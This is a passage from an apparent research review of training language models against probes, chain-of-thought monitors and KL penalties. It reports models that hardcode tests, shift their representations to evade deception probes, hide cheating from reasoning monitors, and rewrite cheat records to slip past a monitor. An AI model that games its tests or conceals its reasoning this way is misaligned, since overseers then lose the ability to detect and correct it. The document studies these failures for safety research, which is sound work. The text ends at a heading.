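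The models learned to hardcode. General deception probes, fitted to unrelated examples of deception, had an AUC of about 0.99 before training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards, although no probe had contributed to the reward. General probes fitted to the same kind of examples after training were also in this lower range, but a new probe fitted to examples of hardcoding had an AUC of 1.00.

The models therefore still encoded the difference between hardcoded and honest answers, but no longer along the direction shared with general deception. They also became more likely to say that hardcoding is acceptable, with the share of such responses rising from 10–40% to 45–65%.

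The perfect score is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers needed labelled examples of hardcoding to fit that probe, so they had to know what they were looking for. Hardcoded functions also look different from real solutions, and a probe might separate them by appearance alone. A general deception probe is attractive because it might catch cheating that nobody has anticipated, but that kind of probe failed.

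Drift also affects concepts that a model has no reason to hide. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a probe to read which item in a prompt belongs to which name. As an open Olmo model went through reinforcement learning on code, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.71. A probe refitted to the later model reached 0.79, recovering only about half of the loss.

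*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the features that a fixed sparse autoencoder found in a model. By the end of training, about 28% of the active features had turned over, with the largest shifts in the layers nearest the output. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the directions that separate reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. But a low cosine similarity is weak evidence of change by itself, because Wehner and Fritz found an average of only 0.25 between ten toxicity probes fitted to different samples from a single model, with no training in between.

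An informative test is whether an old probe still works after further training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Correcting for a rotation of the activations undid about half of the drift, and the rest needed a more complicated adjustment.

A probe getting worse during training is therefore not enough to show that the model evaded it. Researchers also need to know how much the same probe would have worsened without the penalty.

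### What a penalty adds

Studies disagree about whether a probe penalty causes a model's representations to shift. According to the review, Taufeeque and colleagues found no more drift with a probe penalty than without one. Wong and colleagues concluded from the Qwen3-4B coding task that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its representations, even though no gradient passes through the probe.

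In runs with a general deception probe, the probe scored the same answers 0.24 lower, on average, when it read the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. Most of the drift was in layer 22, the layer the probe read. Layer 18 drifted somewhat, layer 9 did not drift, and scores in layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. This pattern suggests that the penalty contributed to the drift.

Training the probe on the right kind of cheating didn't always prevent drift either. The probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs showed no drift when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs. But in seven runs with the training problems in a different order, its scores drifted by −0.32, although it still suppressed cheating.

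One run is more worrying because the probe got worse while appearing to improve. Wong and colleagues had lowered the probe's threshold, so at first it flagged about 60% of the model's answers. These were all false alarms, since the model never cheated. Over 400 steps, the probe's scores drifted down by 0.2 and the flags almost disappeared, so a developer would have seen an honest model and a detector that was becoming more accurate. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on cheats saved from other runs, it caught only 48%, down from 89%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would probably have missed about half of its cheats.

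The penalty in that run presumably favoured honest answers with lower probe scores, and the weight changes that made those answers more likely also lowered the scores of cheating answers. This is only one run, but it is a good reason to keep some known examples of bad behaviour and retest the probe on them, even if the model never misbehaves in training.

Drift can't affect judges that read only the text, but training against one judge can make others less accurate too. In three runs, Wong and colleagues penalised Qwen3-4B using a larger Qwen model as the judge, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges from other developers, none of them used in training, fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. The estimates are rough, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Still, other language models reading the same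 text were poor held-out detectors here. The result supports the guess, raised earlier in the debate over Nanda's post, that evasion through the text would carry over to other detectors.

### A change in what counts as deceptive

Chris Cundy, who worked on both *The Obfuscation Atlas* and the lie-detector study, has publicly disputed that the Qwen3-4B models specifically learned to fool the probe. He thinks reinforcement learning first makes a model cheat, and continued training on its own cheating answers then changes its beliefs about whether cheating is deceptive, which lowers the deception probe's score.

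To test this, Cundy collected answers from the models that had evaded the probe and fine-tuned the original model on them without a detector. He also adapted a quiz that measures whether a model endorses overriding the tests. The table compares these results with those of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Change in probe score on cheats | Quiz answers endorsing the cheat |
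|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, no probe penalty | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from the penalised models | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning on disguised cheats that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

Fine-tuning on the text moved the probe about as much as training with the penalty had. This is strong evidence that cheating text can produce the drift without a detector. Cundy also explains why the drift was concentrated in layer 22. The probe initially separated deception from honesty best in that layer, so a genuine change of belief should show up most clearly there. He also found a large shift in layer 27, which was similar in models trained without any monitor.

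If he is right, the probe may still detect what the model treats as deception, but the model no longer treats this kind of cheating as deceptive. Refitting a general deception probe then wouldn't help, which matches what Taufeeque and colleagues reportedly found. The developer would need to probe for the cheating itself or prevent the change of belief.

The penalty may still have caused the extra drift indirectly, by selecting the text that changed the model's beliefs. The answers Cundy used came from models trained against the probe, and he describes their cheats as sneakier than those of models trained without it. Disguised cheats written without any reinforcement learning had only about half the effect, so something else about the penalised models' answers must matter, but nobody has identified it.

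His account also doesn't easily explain the run in which the model never cheated. That model had no cheating answers to train on, but its probe scores still drifted and the probe's ability to catch cheats fell by almost half. Some of the models trained with screening, by contrast, did learn to cheat, so on Cundy's account their scores should have drifted, but Wong and colleagues found no drift. One possible reason is that those models trained only on cheats that the probe already scored as innocent, so the scores had little room to fall.

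The quiz results are also weak evidence because the samples are small. A rise from 6 to 10 out of 20 could easily be chance, though a rise from 6 to 14 is harder to attribute to chance. Cundy still agrees with the practical advice to keep checking whether a monitor works after training against it.

Probe penalties still worked in *The Obfuscation Atlas* despite the drift. According to the review, combining a strong probe penalty with a strong KL penalty made training much more likely to produce an honest model. With both penalties high enough, honest models passed all the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat, for all four models studied. With weaker penalties, some models learned to write deceptive answers that the probe missed even when the original model read them. By the end of training, these answers often scored lower on the probe than honest ones, so a developer who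 picked the model with the lowest probe score could have picked a deceptive one.

Cundy's account suggests why strong penalties might succeed despite drift. If a penalty stops hardcoding early, the model doesn't train on enough hardcoded answers to change what it treats as deceptive, so the probe stays accurate.

### A reward from a frozen copy

In Goodfire's hallucination study, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B so that drift in the trained model's activations would not affect the reward. Those activations could still drift, so they also tested the probes on them.

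The probes that flagged doubtful claims had no direct role in the reward, so they are a partial test of whether training damages other detectors. On the trained model, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. When the researchers didn't insert corrections into the answer, these figures were 88% and 61%. The same probes had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, but that test used the original model and gave them the exact position of each claim. The probes were therefore still useful after training, but these results can't establish whether they had become worse.

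The reward probes are the more direct test because the model had trained on them. Prasad and colleagues generated 32 responses to each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose the best. They did this once with the probes reading the frozen copy and once with them reading the trained model. The chosen responses corrected or retracted essentially the same share of false claims both times. This is a good result, but it comes from one training run and tests only the ranking of responses, which would not change if every score had fallen by the same amount.

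They also checked whether the model had improved its score in undesirable ways. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it hadn't cut its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, another language model preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

It is harder to judge how much pressure the probes withstood, because only 10 points of the 58% reduction in hallucinations came from changes in the model's own writing. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the 58% doesn't depend on training against a probe.

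### Fitting new probes after training

A frozen copy roughly doubles the memory needed for the model's weights, so a developer might prefer to let a probe deteriorate and fit a new one afterwards. Wehner and Fritz tested this in their toxicity study by measuring the AUC of the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted at the start, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of the test prompts.

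| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The same, with one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
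| The same, with ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When the loss included one probe, the optimiser could lower that probe's score directly. The probe's AUC ended slightly below that of the same kind of probe after ordinary fine-tuning, and a new probe recovered the difference. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered all the scores together and barely changed the ranking of toxic and harmless text, so a new threshold would repair most of the damage.

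Surprisingly, probes deteriorated most when no probe had taken part in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based preferences create pressure to preserve the features the probe uses to tell answers apart. The result could also be a measurement artefact, because the text classifier that chose the preferences in the first row also supplied the toxicity labels for measuring AUC. If the model learned to exploit that classifier's mistakes, the labels would have become less reliable, and even a good probe would seem to get worse.

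Wehner and Fritz used a single random seed and tested toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the three-point reduction from the probe penalty amounts to three responses. They chose toxicity because it is easy to recognise in text, which also makes it easy to label examples for a new probe. A developer worried about deception may have no reliable labels for the trained model's behaviour, and refitting the probe would then be much less useful.

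### Refitting a probe during training

Whether to refit the probe *during* training is more controversial. Nanda expects refitting to make the method more effective, but worries that it would make the model unreadable. A commenter on his post replied that he gives no clear reason for this worry. The commenter argued that if a model has shifted its representations once in a way that a new linear probe can follow, it will probably do so again.

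*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this directly. The researchers trained two models that readily complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B. The loss included a probe and a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. After each model update, the researchers either left the probe frozen, trained it further, or replaced it with a new one. For every refit, the current model reread the same 1,500 labelled answers.

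The frozen probe's loss fell to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, until both were on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still just as easy to separate, as in the earlier example where every score fell by 4. New probes fitted to these models had AUCs of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 for the original models. This supports Nanda's expectation that a developer who trains on a frozen probe can still fit a working one afterwards.

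Refitting removed the benefit of such a shift, because the boundary moved with the activations. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. The model could then keep its loss low only by producing answers with activations like those of the harmless examples, or by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless text. Mostly the first happened. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and new probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text, with AUCs of 0.85–0.90.

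The researchers then used continuously updated probes to make Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe in each layer and to as much as 0.75 with several. After training, new probes detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

These results count against the claim that training on a probe necessarily makes a model unreadable, especially because the gradient passed directly through the probe. The harmfulness scores make the results look tidier than they were. The models hardly ever refused outright. Many of their answers changed the subject or gave useless instructions, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text.

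According to the review, Taufeeque and colleagues found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that periodically retraining the probe made little difference to how often models became honest. Their probe affected only the reward, so the optimiser could not directly shift activations across the probe's decision boundary, and retraining had less to correct.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* supports Nanda's side by showing that new probes can fail. One training objective pulled a model's activations towards a reconstruction of themselves, so that a probe could recover more of what they contained. This removed whatever the probe couldn't recover, and freshly trained probes lost accuracy too. The result shows that training for readability can destroy information as well as expose it, though this objective was different from a penalty on harmful or dishonest answers.

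The experiments with refitted probes were also short, at 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, whereas Nanda is concerned about what happens eventually. When the researchers replaced the harmfulness probe after every update, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers, which was the one early sign of the problem he describes. The training probe read only layer 19, so a developer who checked that layer alone could have missed the change.

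## When does training make written reasoning less informative?

Developers can learn a good deal about a reasoning model without a probe. A second language model, called a monitor, can read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and flag plans to cheat or cause harm. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes this as standard practice among AI companies for deployed models.

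Written reasoning is informative partly because developers mostly reward only the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this affects the reasoning only through its contribution to the answer. The reasoning can therefore reveal things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Writing a plan down can also help a model carry it out. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a model writes that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, which makes skipping them a more likely continuation than an honest solution.

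Written reasoning can fail to inform a monitor because it is unfaithful or because it is illegible. Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful with respect to some behaviour, such as cheating, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that behaviour. Reasoning is legible if the monitor can understand it. A monitor that understands only English will miss a plan written in French, however complete the plan is. If a different monitor succeeds with the same reasoning, the problem was legibility, but if every monitor fails, nobody can be sure which property is missing.

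Baker and colleagues measured how much access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor during a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model found two ways to skip tests, and both spread to nearly every coding task. The researchers could find these cases afterwards with a simple text search, so they could check how many their monitor, GPT-4o, had caught. When GPT-4o read only the model's actions, it caught 40% of one kind and 80% of the other. When it also read the reasoning, it caught 93% and 97%, although it was a much weaker programmer than the model it was monitoring.

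### A penalty for suspicious reasoning

The researchers then tested what happens when the monitor helps set the reward. They trained a less advanced reasoning model to repair small codebases with failing tests. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The researchers counted an answer as a cheat if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This definition missed other kinds of cheating, but they found by inspection that editing the tests was the easiest kind to learn.

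Without a penalty, the model cheated steadily more as training went on. The cheating was plain in its reasoning, and by halfway through training a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every cheat. The penalised model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and didn't set off this monitor. It solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the unpenalised model, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of those cheats.

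A monitor can also help the unpenalised model if the developer uses it to reject answers after training. Baker and colleagues simulated this by drawing up to 32 answers to each problem until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalised model still did better, solving more problems honestly without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted answers began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's rate stayed low. By midway, the penalised model could always produce an accepted answer, while the unpenalised model often couldn't in 32 attempts. Those failures are inconvenient, but the developer can see from them that something is wrong.

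Mowshowitz expects this order, with better behaviour first and evasion later. A developer who could count the real cheats could stop training before evasion began. Baker and colleagues could count them only because they had built the tasks for that purpose. They recommend not penalising reasoning in ordinary training, where nobody can tell when concealment begins.

Selection pressure alone was enough to teach the model to conceal its cheating, since no gradient passed through the monitor. The concealment was also simpler than it first looked. In a forum discussion of *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, one reader suspected that the model had hidden a code in its reasoning, but withdrew the idea after rereading the published example. Most of the example looked like an ordinary attempt to find a bug. The model may not have needed to reason about the cheat, since changing a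 test takes little planning. Baker and colleagues accept that more complex cheats may be much harder to carry out without writing about them.

### Would a monitor that also read the code have worked?

The monitor used to penalise the model could read its reasoning but not its edits. In a comment on the same discussion, Josh Levy argued that this made concealment the easier solution. The model could avoid the penalty if it either stopped cheating or stopped writing about it, and only the first required it to solve the problem. Levy thought the model would almost certainly have stopped cheating if the monitor had also read the edits.

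Baker and colleagues deliberately left out the edits, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. They agree that the model's simple cheats worked only because the edits were missing.

Their earlier detection rates give a rough idea of how much Levy's change might help. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. A monitor that reads everything catches 95% of open cheats, so these score 0.05 on average. If the model hides its intention, the monitor can use only the actions and catches about 60%, so a hidden cheat scores 0.40 on average. Ignoring false alarms, honest work scores higher than a hidden cheat if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. With the monitor that read only the reasoning, a hidden cheat scored nearly 1, so honest work would have to succeed almost every time to match it.

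These rates come from a different model and different cheats, and they would change during training, but they suggest that Levy is right about easy problems and too confident about hard ones. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the judge read the answers themselves, and training against it still greatly reduced its accuracy. Levy also doubts that reading actions would solve the problem in general. An action may be an instruction at the end of a long argument, and may not show on its own whether anything is wrong.

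### When the two rewards conflict

Other experiments have penalised or rewarded reasoning without making it less informative. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, a March 2026 paper by Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a way to predict which will happen. It assumes that the total reward is a sum of two terms, where c is the reasoning and o is the output:

r = r_reasoning(c) + r_output(o)

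The output term favours any computation that leads to good outputs, including what the model does by writing out its steps. The reasoning term acts only on the written reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that a model's reasoning starts out transparent, because current models reason in human language and tend to write down the important steps of a difficult problem. They classify each pair of rewards before training.

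| Relation | Definition | Predicted effect on monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well forces the model to do computation that improves its outputs | Better | Stayed good |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also accurately describes the computation that good outputs need | None | Stayed good |
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the computation that good outputs need | Worse | Much worse |

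A reward for sound steps in a derivation is aligned with a reward for the right answer. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can still state in capitals that it is about to cheat. A penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with a reward for passing tests if the model passes them by cheating.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions in two settings, using both reinforcement learning and learning from feedback in the model's prompt. In one setting, the model had to put a backdoor in code, and the monitor checked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor checked for reasoning about coins.

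The coin-flip task shows that a reward can conflict with readable reasoning even if it has nothing to do with misbehaviour. The model had to keep track of the state, but one of the rewards penalised length, so it learned to use abbreviations. A reader could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. The abbreviations presumably still helped the model, so its reasoning had become less legible, whereas the OpenAI model's reasoning had become unfaithful because it left out the cheating. Every token costs money, so developers have an ordinary reason to shorten reasoning. Baker and colleagues listed this as a possible threat in 2025, though they hadn't yet found it to be a problem.

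The classification can change with the task. For example, a penalty for planning to cheat conflicts with the reward for passing tests mainly on problems the model can rarely solve honestly.

The two-term sum is a simplification. The OpenAI model had to both pass the tests and avoid the monitor, so its reward was closer to a product. A single grader that reads the reasoning and the output together, like the monitor Levy proposed, may give a score that doesn't divide into two terms.

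Some cases are also hard to classify because the developer must know in advance what computation the outputs will need. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses deliberative alignment, in which developers train a model on examples of reasoning about safety rules followed by suitable answers. The author thinks the reasoning and the answers are probably aligned, but finds it hard to say exactly how this works when the training signal applies to each token.

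The experiments also couldn't properly test whether aligned rewards improve monitoring, because monitoring already worked well at the start and had little room to improve.

Conflicting rewards were much harder to optimise than the others, and Kaufmann and colleagues think this explains why some earlier studies found no concealment. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* gives related evidence that models are poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. OpenAI considers this reassuring for now, but doesn't know why models are poor at it or whether that will last.

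### Training that never reads the reasoning

Rewarding only outputs, the obvious way to avoid a conflict, can still change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, shows this effect, which its researchers call feedback spillover.

The policy gradient from earlier shows how. A model first writes reasoning c with probability π(c), then an output o with probability π(o | c). If f(o) is a penalty or reward that depends only on the output, its gradient is:

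E[f(o) · ∇log π(c)] + E[f(o) · ∇log π(o | c)]

The term with π(c) makes reasoning more likely if acceptable outputs tend to follow it. Suppose a detector flags 60% of outputs that follow reasoning which mentions a forbidden shortcut, and 20% of outputs that follow reasoning which doesn't. If each flagged output receives a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.6 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training then favours reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut, even though the penalty is based only on the output.

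The π(o | c) term concerns only the output, but the same weights also produce the reasoning. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may therefore learn to make everything it writes look safe.

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues first reported spillover in July 2025, in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the report covered a single task and a cheat that needed little or no reasoning. The group's later paper used three tasks and averaged ten runs for each condition, and the group describes the results in a post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*.

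In one task, Qwen3-8B could reliably find the answer only by reading the script that checked answers. The researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the script, using either a text search or a language-model judge to detect them. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning less often mentioned reading the script. In another task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose randomly chosen answers appeared in a hint. After training with a penalty for mentioning the hint in the output, the model still used the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning.

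The third task is weaker evidence. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty if the output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expansion disappeared from the reasoning too. A commenter pointed out that the model might have stopped expanding the derivative, in which case it had concealed nothing. One of the researchers agreed that this was a large change in how the model reasoned but not obfuscation.

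Each term in the formula has a possible remedy. "Mind & face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so pressure on the second model's weights can't spread to the first. "Reward targeting" trains the reasoning on the task reward but not on the output penalty.

With both remedies, spillover disappeared in the script task and the model kept a high reward. In the polynomial task, most of the expanded derivatives returned to the reasoning without lowering the reward. In the hint task, the two remedies together preserved mentions of the hint but left the reward near zero. Each remedy alone also preserved the mentions but lowered the reward. The paper's abstract claims better monitoring and task performance overall, while the post claims only comparable or better performance in two of the three settings.

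Under Kaufmann and colleagues' definitions, a reward that ignores the written reasoning can't conflict with it, but their framework concerns tasks in which the model has to do important work in that reasoning. Spillover may therefore not be a counterexample, since the spillover researchers say that their models left out steps they didn't need to write down, or described a method other than the one they had used. So training on outputs seems most likely to remove remarks that would reveal a simple cheat, and less likely to remove the working for a complex one.

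### Reasoning graded by accident

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, all else being equal, AI developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice". Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally given graders access to reasoning.

Anthropic reported its error in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward could read the model's reasoning, and in some cases it passed the reasoning to a preference model that scored answers. The affected episodes involved office work, the use of computer interfaces, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

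Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed the final model's reasoning much, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The SHADE-Arena test measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. That rate is still low. Mythos Preview was also more capable than the earlier models, so the rise can't be attributed to the error alone.

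Other evidence was more reassuring. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model's performance didn't suffer, so it probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. Anthropic concludes that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. But the model can still leave out an unflattering motive if acting on it doesn't require such thinking.

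Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this had happened before. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff were unclear whether they wanted to avoid this.

Redwood, a non-profit that researches AI safety, thinks the 8% error would have been easy to find. Someone could have inspected the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes were affected, a sample that size would include none of them only about once in 4,000 tries. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that one, a developer could automatically change the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else the same and check whether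 the reward changes.

Redwood's essay also praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors, scanned its earlier training runs and found that some of its graders had read the reasoning too. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the full records of the model's attempts).

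OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect, mainly because access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability results stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. These results came from the tests in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measure how much a monitor can learn from reasoning. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found the same score, but didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

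Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. But the comparison of graders could detect only fairly large effects, so a 1% difference caused by the reasoning could have gone unnoticed. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts.

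The review describes a case the checks would miss. Suppose the model mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those. With 1.5% of trajectories affected, the grader would penalise about 15 in every million. Average scores and monitorability results would hardly change, but the model could still learn not to mention such goals. Redwood thinks frontier training may be so large that even this fraction amounts to more training than most published experiments on concealment have used.

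OpenAI addressed the question of scale by running experiments that deliberately applied optimisation pressure. All but one affected more samples than had been affected in any of the released models, and the reasoning properties OpenAI studied didn't change substantially. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. It doubts that the results carry over to rare admissions of bad motives, which may respond to training at a different speed.

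The reviewer put the chance that OpenAI's error had suppressed such admissions at about 3%. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do serious damage, because the model would need to plan it. The more likely loss is early evidence that a model has bad goals. OpenAI has continued to rely on monitoring. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a 2026 critique of its tests, reports that OpenAI used reasoning monitors while training and evaluating its Astra model. The critique argues that it is still unclear how much of what matters such monitors can catch.

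Anthropic also tested whether deliberate rewriting could hide cheats from its training monitor. Mythos Preview rewrote the records of cheats that the monitor reliably caught, to make them less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every cheat often enough to raise a serious alert. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's explanations between them, about 40% of the cheats were no longer caught that often. Anthropic considers this setup unrealistically severe because it doesn't train on the monitor.

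Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that accidental grading isn't the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's seem to. He notes that Claude models sometimes think in their output, where training does act on it, and don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output. Anthropic also acknowledges that training on outputs could affect reasoning. In addition, it begins each model's training partly with transcripts from earlier Claude models, the oldest of which had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could therefore inherit habits formed under that pressure even if no grader ever reads its own reasoning.

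## Can a KL penalty keep training from finding a way round?

A KL penalty penalises every departure the trained model makes from its starting model, whereas a detector can lower the reward only for behaviour it flags. Strong KL penalties were associated with honesty in both the lie-detector study and *The Obfuscation Atlas*, but whether developers can rely on them depends on what the penalty measures.

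KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) is the trained model's, the divergence is:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero if the two models match and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

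E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The best possible model under this objective is the one given earlier by the emoji formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence and the best model is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect. The penalty keeps some of the starting model's diversity, but GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning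 for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the penalised objective can itself reduce diversity.

The Bayesian reading also suggests a limit to what a KL penalty can prevent. Bayes' rule doesn't correct false evidence, so if the reward overrates a hack, the posterior moves towards the hack.

### A rare hack with a large reward

Suppose the starting model hacks in 0.1% of its answers, and a hack earns 3 more than any other answer. These numbers are close to those in the Qwen3-4B coding study. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (which usually generate images), gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs at the optimum. For the hack it is:

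odds of hacking = (0.001/0.999) · exp(3/β)

At β = 1 the reward multiplies the odds of hacking by about 20, and the best model hacks about 2% of the time. At β = 0.5 it hacks about 29% of the time, and at β = 0.3 about 96%. A developer who reduced β from 1 to 0.3 to let the model learn faster would make hacking almost constant.

If a behaviour has starting probability p, a model can make it certain by dropping every answer that doesn't show it and scaling up the remaining answers in proportion. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/p), which is 6.9 nats for a probability of 0.001. It depends only on p, so it is the same whether the behaviour is formatting code oddly or deleting a user's files.

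The penalty therefore depends on how unlikely a behaviour was in the original model, not on how harmful it is. In the lie-detector study, the original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, so training it to lie every time would add only 1.5 nats of KL divergence. Training a model to always use a harmless, useful technique that it originally used once in a million answers would add 13.8 nats.

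### Why the penalty can still help

In the example above, no honest answer earned the extra 3. If some do, the formula raises their probability too. Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the starting model, so whichever way of earning the reward was more common stays more common. This table shows how often the best model hacks if some of its honest attempts earn the same reward as the hack.

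| β | No honest attempt succeeds | 1% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

With a 20% success rate, even a weak penalty leaves hacking at about 0.5%. When the model has no honest way to succeed, a penalty of the same strength leaves hacking at 96%. This supports the view that the outcome depends on what the task still rewards.

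The same reasoning applies to evading a detector. Suppose a detector removes the reward for ordinary cheats but misses a kind that the starting model produces once in a million answers. Honest attempts succeed once in a hundred and earn the same reward. Without a KL penalty, a model that always succeeds honestly and a model that always evades the detector score equally well, so the path of training determines which one the developer gets. With the penalty, the model that maximises reward minus the penalty keeps the starting model's ratio of 10,000 honest successes to each evasion. A KL penalty can therefore complement a detector by discouraging rare cheats that the detector misses.

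That protection fails if evasion gets a much higher reward than honesty. If the reward for an undetected cheat were 3 higher than for an honest success, then at β = 0.3 the cheat's odds relative to honest success would be multiplied by about 22,000. That would outweigh the 10,000-to-1 handicap, and the best model would choose the cheat over honest success about 69% of the time.

The formula also treats every problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a hack it learns on problems it can't solve may spread to problems it can solve. Training may also stop long before the optimum, and the model may then hack much less than the formula predicts.

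### Rewards with extreme errors

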